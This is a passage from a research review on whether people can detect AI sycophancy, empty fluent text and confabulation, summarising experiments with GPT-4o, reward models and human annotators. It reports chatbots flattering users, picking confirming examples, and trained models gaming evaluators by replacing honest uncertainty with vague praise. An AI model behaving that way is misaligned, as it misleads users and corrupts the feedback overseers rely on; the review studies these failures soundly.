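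Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such approval affects people. In the first, 804 people each read one of four quarrels from the forum and imagined themselves as the poster. Forum users had blamed all four posters, but GPT-4o had cleared them. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the sycophantic replies were GPT-4o's own answers. For the critical replies, GPT-4o rewrote those answers to blame the poster, keeping its usual style but using a human commenter's arguments. Some participants read a plain version of the reply and others a warm, chatty one.

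The second experiment, with 801 people, reused the plain replies but told some participants that a person had written them. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns talking with GPT-4o about a real conflict from their lives. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after sycophantic replies than after critical ones, in points on scales that run up to 7.

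| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

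In the live chat, people who got sycophantic replies felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or change than those who got critical ones. Some participants also wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. After critical replies, 75% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones.

These ratings suggest, but don't prove, that many people missed the flattery. The integrity score combined several judgements, including how truthful and how genuine the adviser seemed, and someone who recognised a reply as flattery would be unlikely to rate the adviser as more genuine. But a person could notice that a chatbot was being kind and still prefer it. None of the ratings in the table directly measured whether people noticed flattery.

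Stanford's news report on the study, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, makes a more direct claim. It states that participants found both kinds of AI objective "at the same rate" and infers that they couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable. The evidence for this seems thin. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues describe using GPT-4o to search participants' written comments for any remark that the AI was objective or unbiased. Such remarks appeared in 7% of comments on the sycophantic AI and 8% of those on the critical one. More than nine in ten participants didn't mention objectivity, so the similar rates show little about whether they could tell the two apart. Also, neither version in the live chat was objective, because each one's verdict was set before the user typed anything.

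In the second experiment, sycophantic replies had stronger effects on people who saw the adviser as more objective. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it changed their view of the quarrel about as much. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic.

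All of these effects are differences between the approval and disapproval groups. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) compared agreeable and disagreeable chatbots on divisive political issues. People saw the agreeable ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as biased. According to the summary in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, short conversations with agreeable chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. However, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy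 and Decisions* that standard chatbots had no effect on political attitudes.

### Two chatbots and a broken program

The harm from flattery is easier to measure when people are fixing a computer program than in quarrels or politics, which rarely have an agreed answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. The students used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Both chatbots were built on GPT-4.1.

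Another model, hidden from the student, identified the student's misconception and passed it to the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to go along with the student. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected the mistake. In a test of both on 80 questions that contained a misconception, a judging model rated the sycophantic chatbot more validating 90% of the time and the other more accurate 68% of the time.

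The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, so that they would bring their own ideas to the chatbot. They then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix it. The researchers scored each repaired program by its F1 score, which combines the share of target cases the program finds with the share of its positive calls that are correct. Students using the less sycophantic chatbot achieved, on average, 49% of the improvement possible from fixing all four errors. Those using the sycophantic one achieved 5%, which was indistinguishable from no improvement.

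The students had asked the two chatbots similar shares of mistaken questions and relied on them about equally. But they spent much more of their time following bad advice when they used the sycophantic chatbot. One student got code for a problem that didn't exist, took this as a sign that they were on the right track, and spent several turns trying to make the code run.

Afterwards, an interviewer asked the students to compare the two chatbots. Twelve had noticed no difference, and five had noticed one but attributed it to things like formatting, tone or depth of explanation. Only seven described anything like sycophancy, such as a chatbot that agreed too readily or offered no other ideas. Bo and colleagues report that 71% did not notice the sycophancy, counting the five who noticed some other difference. Because the sample is small, the share who would notice in a larger group of similar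 students could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

Some students blamed their own questions. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because the questions were not open-ended. Another noticed the validation but added that "it could have been the way I prompted". A chatbot's answers do depend on the question, which makes sycophancy easy to explain away.

The students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. But they rated the less sycophantic one higher for suggesting alternatives, and felt that they were more engaged and improved the program more when using that chatbot. So they noticed some effects of the sycophancy, although most could not name it as the cause.

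Half of the students also said they had seen chatbots in everyday life contradict themselves to keep agreeing. They knew sycophancy existed, but most failed to recognise it while it was happening to them. They also had an advantage over ordinary users, because they had just used two chatbots and been asked to compare them. But they had used each chatbot on a different program, so no student saw two replies to the same question.

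### Why the flattered person is badly placed to see it

Sycophantic replies often don't sound like flattery. According to Stanford, the models rarely wrote that the user was "right" and tended to use neutral, academic language. One user asked if they were wrong to spend two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. Without complimenting the user, the model called this "unconventional" but said it seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

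The user's existing opinion makes the problem worse. People judge an adviser partly by whether its answers seem right, and the answer that seems right to them is usually the one they already believe. Suppose a user is 80% sure of being right in a quarrel and consults an adviser who judges quarrels correctly 90% of the time. The user should expect this adviser to agree with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

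A flatterer agrees every time, and a good judge agrees 74% of the time. If the user starts out thinking the adviser is equally likely to be either, one agreeing answer raises the chance of a flatterer only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.74), or 57%, because the user expected a good judge to agree too.

Disagreement would rule out a flatterer, but it might make the user suspect incompetence. An adviser who guesses will disagree half the time, while a good one should disagree only 26% of the time. If the user first thought the two equally likely, one disagreement lowers the chance that the adviser is good from 50% to 0.26/(0.26 + 0.50), or 34%. The user has reasoned correctly but now thinks less of the adviser for disagreeing, even if the adviser was right.

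One student in Bo and colleagues' experiment reacted in much this way. The student believed that a model was not overfitting (fitting the quirks of its training data too closely). The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that it was, but the student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low mark for reliability because of it. Users may have reasoned in the same way when political chatbots that disagreed with them seemed biased.

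Users also can't see what the chatbot would have told someone else. In the live-chat experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the sycophantic chatbot's messages raised the other person's point of view, a far smaller share than for the critical version.

Some users look for something to compare a chatbot's answer with. Two of the students said they always ask chatbots for alternatives or for the downsides of their own ideas. Reddit users describe catching sycophancy by comparing different AI systems and testing whether a chatbot's answers stay consistent. But people who post about this already suspect sycophancy, so their accounts don't show how many users would think to check.

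### Misleading people with true examples

A biased choice of examples can mislead a user without any praise to notice, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* shows how with a mathematical model. A user sees some evidence, d₀, and gives each possible explanation h a probability, p(h | d₀). They pick one explanation, h*, according to those probabilities and tell the chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and draws its next example, d₁, from the world as it is. The user then applies Bayes' rule:

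p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) · p(h | d₀).

Over many rounds, the user's belief settles on whichever explanation best predicts what the world produces. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws d₁ from p(d | h*), so it picks examples that would be typical if the user were right. The user doesn't know this and applies the same rule as before.

Across many users, the average belief in each explanation then stays the same. The overall chance of seeing a particular example is now the sum of p(d₁ | h*) · p(h* | d₀) over all the explanations users might pick. Bayes' rule divides by the same sum, so the two sums cancel and leave p(h | d₀). But each user keeps getting examples that fit their own explanation and becomes surer of it.

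For instance, suppose that explanations A and B are equally likely at first, and that 80% of examples are red if A is true but only 20% if B is. A sycophantic chatbot shows a user who picks A a red example 80% of the time, which raises their belief in A to 80%, and a blue one 20% of the time, which lowers it to 20%. On average, their belief in A rises from 50% to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Users who pick B likewise become 68% sure of B on average, so belief in A still averages 50% across both groups. If A is true, an unbiased chatbot would have raised average belief in A to 68% in both groups.

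Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, using GPT-5.1 and a puzzle based on one that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them another sequence.

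If someone guessed that the numbers go up by two, a chatbot told to confirm guesses might offer 8-10-12, while one told to contradict them might offer 2-8-14. Both sequences fit the true rule, so neither chatbot has said anything false, but only 2-8-14 shows that the guess is too narrow. Another group saw even numbers unrelated to their guesses, and another used GPT-5.1 with no instructions on how to choose sequences.

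| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers unrelated to the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the chatbot without instructions became slightly more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong. Those who saw unrelated sequences were five times as likely to find the rule. The difference in success between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance. The confidence figures may also be unreliable, because 16.1% of the group that saw unrelated sequences never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

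A fifth group used a chatbot that praised their thinking but was not instructed which sequences to choose. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so praise seems to have done no more harm than the ordinary chatbot's choice of examples. A user who watched only for praise could easily miss the problem with the examples. The experiment did not ask people whether they thought the chatbot was siding with them, and a number puzzle matters much less to most people than a quarrel or a political belief.

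### When people do notice

Readers can recognise strong flattery when asked about it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write replies to people in personal and work conflicts. The replies came in five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. An affirmative reply gives polite, limited support, while a hyper-sycophantic one glorifies the user. About 1,000 people rated the replies on six statements, such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective."

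Average scores rose with the intended level of flattery, with an especially large increase from affirmative to sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence peaked at the neutral or affirmative level and fell for the two most flattering levels. This need not contradict the higher trust that Cheng and colleagues found, because they compared sycophantic replies only with critical ones, and Yu and Rau's readers also trusted critical replies less than moderate ones. Many of the sycophantic replies about quarrels may also have been mild enough to pass as ordinary support.

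This test is still easier than real use. Participants judged a series of replies to invented situations, so they could compare replies, and they could tell from the six statements what to look for. One statement, that the reply "aligned with my point of view", would be just as true of an honest answer to a user who was right. Average scores in the right order also don't show how often one person would correctly object to a single reply.

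Replies from ordinary chatbots may also be harder to judge than the most extreme ones in the experiment. Yu and Rau had ten current models respond to 20 real conflicts, then had models rate the replies on the same six statements. Most averages were low to moderate on the seven-point scale. Even the most sycophantic models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.1, averaged only a little over 4.3.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars live with GPT-4o, typically for about six minutes. Every chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the user's opinion. Some then kept giving both sides, while others argued only for the user's side. Some of each kind praised the user, and the rest kept a neutral tone.

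Participants noticed the change of stance only a little. They rated the shifting chatbots 4.58 out of 7 for adapting to their views, but gave 4.01 to those that had kept to both sides. Whether the shift seemed authentic depended on the tone:

| | Gave both sides | Took the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Praising tone | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Taking the user's side made a chatbot seem less authentic when it was already full of praise, but more authentic when its tone was neutral. People therefore grew suspicious of the most obvious kind of sycophancy and were more accepting of the subtler kind. The effect was modest, and participants had an unusual clue because they had seen the chatbot's balanced opening before it took their side. A user who gives an opinion in the first message doesn't see this.

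Suspicion may not help much either. In the first experiment on quarrels, sycophancy raised trust in the adviser's integrity, and a warm tone cut that gain by 0.57 points, which was most of it. This fits Sun and Wang's result. But Cheng and colleagues found that the warm tone made no significant difference to how far the reply changed people's minds about who was right.

### Useful advice from a sycophantic chatbot

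Even if people rarely spot flattery, they may still be better off with an ordinary chatbot than with none. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this in March 2026 with 1,510 Americans. Each person made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, or what tax someone owed. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or chatted for a few minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbot had either ordinary instructions or instructions to support the user's leaning.

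The ordinary version was sycophantic too. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet users who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than opposite-leaning people who decided alone, so the chatbot didn't simply push people further the way they already leaned. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82.3% had predicted that users would end up further apart.

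On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, a small gain that would move an average person to about the 55th percentile. Conversations with more facts and more opposing arguments brought people closer together, which suggests that the chatbot helped by passing on useful information. The chatbot also made people more confident in their choices, including those based on personal preference, where there was no evidence that they had chosen better.

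These results conflict less with the experiments on quarrels than they first appear to. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, it did less to bring people together, so the added sycophancy still pulled them towards their own side. But they ended up no further apart than people who had decided alone, a comparison group the experiments on quarrels lacked. The decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study also came with a full description of the problem, whereas a chatbot advising on a quarrel usually has only the user's account.

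Users also rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable, although nobody had told them that the chatbots differed in sycophancy. They may have sensed that it gave them less information. By contrast, people in the experiments on quarrels preferred the sycophantic version, but the alternative there was a chatbot that told them they were in the wrong.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to take their side and discount the advice accordingly. Someone can do this without recognising flattery in any particular answer. In signal detection terms, this is closer to a change in criterion than to better discrimination, because the user becomes more suspicious of all agreement. The discount works only while the chatbot is about as sycophantic as the user expects, and it would also make the user undervalue honest agreement.

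Experience with chatbots may help people apply this discount. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after talking to a chatbot than less frequent users did. Among the students repairing programs, sycophancy also damaged the beliefs of frequent chatbot users less. Yet Bo and colleagues found that these users were no more likely than the others to notice the sycophancy.

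## Can readers recognise fluent text that says little?

Researchers have studied lay readers less on empty fluency than on made-up facts or flattery. No experiment seems to have shown ordinary readers informative and empty answers one at a time. Such an experiment would be harder to set up than one on made-up facts, because whether an answer is empty depends on the reader. The closest evidence comes from professional editors, from people choosing between two answers, and from older research on vague statements.

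### What professional editors call slop

"Slop" is a popular word for low-quality AI text. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts, mostly in language technology, machine learning and writing, to define it. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors, seven repetition, and five low density (many words for little information). The researchers sorted the replies into seven codes: density, relevance, factuality, bias, structure, coherence and tone. Density and relevance come closest to empty fluency. In their guide's example of irrelevance, a runner asks how to improve a marathon time and gets the answer that running is good for the heart and the mood.

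Three professional copy-editors, each with 15 to 30 years' experience, then marked up news articles and short answers to search queries. People wrote some of the articles, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro wrote the others. The short answers averaged 55 words and came from several models, including Mistral 7B. The editors first said whether each whole text was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and gave them codes. All three worked on the same 45 articles and 10 short answers so the researchers could compare their judgements.

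The editors largely highlighted the same passages. On average, 64% to 80% of what one editor marked overlapped with what another had marked, depending on the pair. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the scoring counts text as perfect agreement when neither editor marked it. The scoring also doesn't correct for chance, although one editor marked about ten passages per text and another only three.

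But the editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Shaib and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of texts on which two editors agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11.

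A low κ can be misleading when one label is rare. Suppose two editors agree on 90 of 100 texts. If each calls half the texts slop, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.80. If each calls only ten texts slop, chance agreement is 82%, because both say "not slop" most of the time, and κ falls to 0.44. The researchers therefore also calculated Gwet's AC₁, which has the same form as κ but sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of texts called slop. In the second case, AC₁ would be 0.88.

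The editors' AC₁ scores were higher but still low, at 0.07, 0.16 and 0.21. They called about 36% of texts slop, and at that rate both coefficients imply that two editors gave the same verdict on only about half to three-fifths of the texts. The uneven split between labels therefore explains little of the disagreement. Agreement was somewhat higher on news articles, where AC₁ ranged from 0.12 to 0.42.

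The editors disagreed partly because they weighted the faults differently. Across all the texts, each of the seven codes made a verdict of slop more likely, and irrelevance, low density and tone had the strongest effects. But in the news articles, low density was the only code that clearly predicted one editor's verdicts. Four codes, including low density, clearly predicted another editor's verdicts, and none clearly predicted the third's.

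The type of text also affected what the readers judged to be "slop". In news, the judgement depended on density, relevance, bias, coherence and tone. In the short answers, which are more like chatbot replies, factual errors and poor structure predicted it best, perhaps because a short answer has little room for padding. Someone who calls a chatbot's answer "slop" may therefore not be complaining about emptiness at all. The readers in this study find faults in prose for a living, so lay readers are unlikely to use the word more consistently.

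Language models did no better at reproducing the editors' judgements. Given the same guide, GPT-5 labelled 8% of the texts slop and identified only 12% of the texts the editors had labelled slop.

### Lay readers with a definition

Readers might agree more if they were asked a more specific question. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that disregards truth. The researchers asked lay readers about four faults. Two involve emptiness. Empty rhetoric is fluent, persuasive text without substance, such as a claim that a red car "combines style, charm, and adventure", and weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement. The other two are unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

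Each of 1,200 Americans read the definition of a fault and one exchange with an AI assistant, then said whether the reply had that fault. Ten people judged each of 30 replies for each fault. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is also 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. α was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and 0.03 for weasel words. If half the votes were "yes", an α of 0.18 would mean two readers agreed 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

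This doesn't show that the readers failed to notice empty replies. They may have had different standards for what counts as empty. The study had no replies known in advance to be sound or empty, so it can't measure how often readers caught empty replies or wrongly flagged sound ones. Some replies seem to have been clear cases. OpenAI's o3-mini, which judged the same replies, matched the majority vote on empty rhetoric 70% of the time overall, but always matched it when at least eight of the ten readers agreed.

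Another 300 people saw o3-mini's verdicts and reasoning before saying whether they agreed. For empty rhetoric, they agreed in 96% of their responses. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning probably influenced them. Nobody saw a wrong verdict with an equally fluent explanation, so the readers may have recognised the emptiness once the model pointed it out, or they may just have deferred to the model.

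Failing to notice this kind of emptiness may do limited harm. In a simulated shop, an assistant described three products and evaluators chose one. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect on the quality of their choices, while paltering (misleading people with true statements) made them much worse. Evaluators also didn't seem to give lower ratings for empty rhetoric. After the researchers trained small Llama models to satisfy evaluators, empty rhetoric increased by 39.8%, yet over 80% of replies got the top rating. In one case, a customer asked which televisions had an OLED screen. Before training, the model replied that the records didn't specify the screen type for two of them. Afterwards, it said that those two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality".

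### Reading meaning into vague text

Readers may accept empty text because they assume it means something and supply the meaning themselves. *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) tested an extreme case years before chatbots became common. The study used ten sentences, such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events", from websites that arrange buzzwords at random. In the first experiment, 279 Canadian students rated how profound the sentences were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat profound" (2) and "fairly profound" (3), and 27% of the students gave an average rating above 3.

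Readers could still partly tell these sentences from meaningful ones. In a later experiment, 232 Americans gave the random sentences an average profundity score of 2.29 and real motivational quotations 3.13. The spread of the scores suggests that about one person in seven found the random sentences at least as profound as the quotations. In another experiment, which mixed random sentences with vague tweets by the self-help author Deepak Chopra, the share was more than one in three. Participants in that experiment gave only 1.44 to plain truths such as "Newborn babies require constant attention".

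Pennycook and colleagues distinguish between a general readiness to find things profound (criterion, in the terms used for made-up facts) and the ability to tell meaningful statements from meaningless ones (discrimination). Both seemed to matter. People who rated the random sentences highly tended to rate the quotations highly too (a correlation of 0.43), which suggests that some of them were just generous. Those who did better on reasoning puzzles were slightly better at telling the random sentences from the quotations in one experiment (0.23), but not clearly so in the next (0.10).

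Pennycook and colleagues told participants to think about what each statement might mean, without hinting that it might mean nothing. The researchers suggest that people naturally expect statements in a psychology study to mean something. Chatbot users probably make a similar assumption about answers to their own questions.

Vague text can also seem more specific than it is. Pennycook and colleagues describe a 1949 demonstration in which the psychologist Bertram Forer gave students the same 13 statements from an astrology book, presented as their individual results from a personality test. One statement was "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." Every student accepted at least eight statements as accurate. Chatbot advice that would suit almost anyone could seem personal in the same way.

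These experiments measured whether people found statements profound or accurate, not whether they learned anything from them. Empty chatbot text is also usually plainer than random buzzwords. "Storage always matters" is true and easy to understand, and that ease may keep readers from noticing how little it tells them. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites earlier research in which people judged text that was easier to process as more credible and of higher quality, regardless of its content.

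### Two answers side by side

People seem to do better when they can compare two answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to add one of these features, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer. To add length, they told GPT-4o to make the answer longer but change nothing else, so the extra text should have been mostly padding. To add vagueness, they told it to mention many aspects of the topic without giving enough detail about them.

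For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. They chose the answer they preferred, or called it a tie, and gave a reason. The researchers also tested four reward models, which are trained on people's choices between answers and used to score answers during a chatbot's training. The table shows how often a majority of the people, and the reward models on average, preferred the answer with the added feature.

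| Added feature | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less than the models | About 61% |
| List structure | About the same as the models | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less than people |

The researchers also asked three general chatbots, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to pick the better answer. The chatbots also favoured long and vague answers more than people did, and they chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time.

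The encouraging result for vagueness came from three of the researchers, not from lay readers. They judged the pairs because the questions were about research on language technology. They knew the subject and had designed the rewrites, so they could probably recognise a vague answer easily. For each of the other four features, the researchers recruited 300 people in the US and UK through the platform Prolific. These people had no special training in the subjects, but they had passed the platform's test for AI-related tasks and were probably more careful than most users.

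The results for length and jargon are therefore the best evidence about ordinary readers. A majority preferred the shorter answer in about two-thirds of the pairs with a clear winner, and the plainer one in about four-fifths. However, a majority vote makes a preference look stronger than it is in individual readers. If all the pairs were equally hard, a majority would choose the shorter answer 66% of the time even if each reader chose it only about 61% of the time. Readers may also pick the shorter answer to save time, without noticing that the longer one adds nothing.

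People may also be less discerning when answers differ in several ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the controlled pairs. The researchers suggest that a feature is easier to notice when little else differs. In ordinary answers, jargon may also come with useful detail.

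The reward models relied on these features more than people did. In the controlled pairs, people chose answers with more of a feature slightly less often (average correlation −0.12), while the models chose them more often (0.36). Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Further training on examples that marked the long, vague or jargon-filled answer as the worse one reduced the models' preference for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, and for vagueness from about 61% to 38.5%. Without such a correction, a reward model could train a chatbot to pad its answers even though people prefer shorter ones.

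### Why comparing is easier

A second answer gives readers something to judge the first against. Someone who doesn't know how long eggs keep may accept "it depends on a number of factors" until they see another reply that says "about a week".

Readers comparing two answers also don't need a cut-off. They pick the one that feels better, and are right with probability Φ(d′/√2), as with the AUC. Choosing the shorter answer 61% of the time corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4. If the same reader saw the answers one at a time and had a neutral cut-off (c = 0), they would object to about 58% of the padded answers and 42% of the concise ones. With a lenient cut-off (c = 1), they would object to only 21% of the padded answers and 12% of the concise ones. This calculation is rough because it treats preference as a measure of discrimination. But it suggests that somebody who usually prefers the concise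 answer in a pair could still accept four out of five padded answers when shown them one at a time.

People's ratings of single answers tend to be lenient. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early model, on a scale from 1 to 7, and about 80% of the answers scored above the midpoint. People also chose between pairs of the same answers, and in 58% of 500 comparisons the choice didn't match the ratings. Mismatches were more common when the two answers seemed close in quality, and some were mild, with a tie by one method and a winner by the other.

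Rating answers singly may not always be worse than comparing them for spotting emptiness. From examples where the two methods disagreed, Bansal and colleagues concluded that people rated denser answers higher when judging them alone, but paid more attention to accuracy when comparing. So readers may have some sense of how much a single answer says. They can also notice extreme irrelevance. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators correctly marked down the relevance of answers that a model had written for a different question. However, the researchers suspect that first impressions also influenced ratings of other faults.

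Another problem with single ratings is that people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts' average aesthetic ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. The experts agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs.

Choices between pairs aren't very stable either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called that answer "much better", but 59% of the time when they had called it only "slightly better". Even a side-by-side comparison may not reliably reveal the difference between a vague answer and a more specific one if that difference strikes the reader as slight.

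## Can users say which failure they are looking at?

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether users can tell these failures apart. Such a test would ask lay readers to sort a mix of answers into four groups: made-up, flattering, fluent but empty, and sound. The nearest evidence comes from people who labelled other kinds of error, users' accounts of bad answers, and questionnaires. It suggests that people often notice a fault but mislabel it.

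An invented example shows what a sorting test would measure. Suppose readers sort 100 answers of each kind, with these results:

| Actual kind | Called sound | Called false | Called flattering | Called empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Sycophantic | 60 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Empty | 50 | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| Sound | 75 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Readers object to 60 of the 100 confabulated answers but call only 30 of the 100 false, so they detect 60% of the failures and correctly diagnose 30%.

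That row could mislead on its own, because a reader who called every suspicious answer "false" would correctly label every confabulation they noticed without any skill at diagnosis. The other rows would show the habit, since the same reader would call flattering and empty answers false too. In the table, "false" makes up half of the objections to confabulated answers, a quarter of those to sycophantic answers and a fifth of those to empty ones, so these imaginary readers can tell the faults apart to some extent. Their complaints are still a poor guide to what went wrong, since only 35 of the 70 answers they call empty are actually empty.

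### How well people label errors

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) comes close to measuring whether people can name an error separately from whether they can spot one. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying task compared short computer-written texts, such as weather forecasts and phone descriptions, with the data behind them. They highlighted errors and put each one into one of six categories, including contradictory, misleading, incoherent and repetitive. The researchers checked 108 of these labels and judged 49 correct, 4 partly correct and 31 incorrect. Another 17 marked a real error but gave the wrong category, and the researchers could not decide on the remaining 7. Leaving out the partly correct labels, the workers had miscategorized 17 of the 66 real errors they found, or about a quarter.

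These workers had definitions to follow and data to check against, which chatbot users usually lack. But some of their categories were similar, and "misleading" is probably easier to confuse with "contradictory" than flattery is with a wrong date. The one-in-four figure may therefore be too low or too high for the three failures.

How well people agree when labelling errors depends heavily on the labels. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), annotators sorted errors in computer-written basketball reports into categories such as wrong numbers and wrong names. They agreed well on the type of error (κ = 0.79), and most disagreements arose because someone had missed an error.

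Agreement was patchier in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), where crowdworkers checked summaries against the original documents. They agreed more on whether a summary contained any factual error (Krippendorff's α = 0.53) or added unsupported facts (α = 0.56) than on whether it distorted something in the original (α = 0.19).

Labels for influence on a listener also seem to be hard to apply. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), crowdworkers read conversations between AI agents and judged whether each of four kinds of influence was present. Two people who read the same conversation agreed 68% of the time (κ = 0.27).

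Liang and colleagues also asked lay readers about unverified claims, the fault on their list closest to confabulation. Agreement was as low as for empty rhetoric (α = 0.18 for both). But each participant looked for only one fault in one reply, so the results can't show whether a reader would have mistaken an empty reply for an unsupported one.

### Mistaking one fault for another

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* gives clearer evidence that people misname errors. Crowdworkers checked answers from 2023 models for ten types of error. Some answers had been paired with the wrong question. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than other answers from the same models. Pairing an answer with the wrong question doesn't make it false, and the instructions had told the crowdworkers to judge the facts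 regardless of the request.

The confusion had limits, since the workers didn't fault the misplaced answers for extra repetition or for refusing to help. Those faults are easy to check. Factual errors take more effort to check, so readers are more likely to judge them from a general bad impression. A chatbot user who gets an evasive answer could likewise think the chatbot has its facts wrong.

Tone caused a similar mistake. In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers instructed models to sound either assertive or cautious, then checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because they took hesitancy as a sign of falsehood. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers, which tended to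 be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

### How users explain bad answers

Users' accounts show what they look for, but not whether they are right. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 82% knew that chatbots make things up and 68% said they had experienced it. Of those who had, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign.

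The survey is only weak evidence that people infer falsehood from bad writing, which would be a poor strategy because confabulations are usually fluent. One typical comment was that answers were "inconsistent or simply wrong", so many respondents may have spotted the error itself. The survey also covers only the confabulations that people noticed. Another 14% weren't sure whether they had seen any, including one person who hadn't noticed any but couldn't rule it out.

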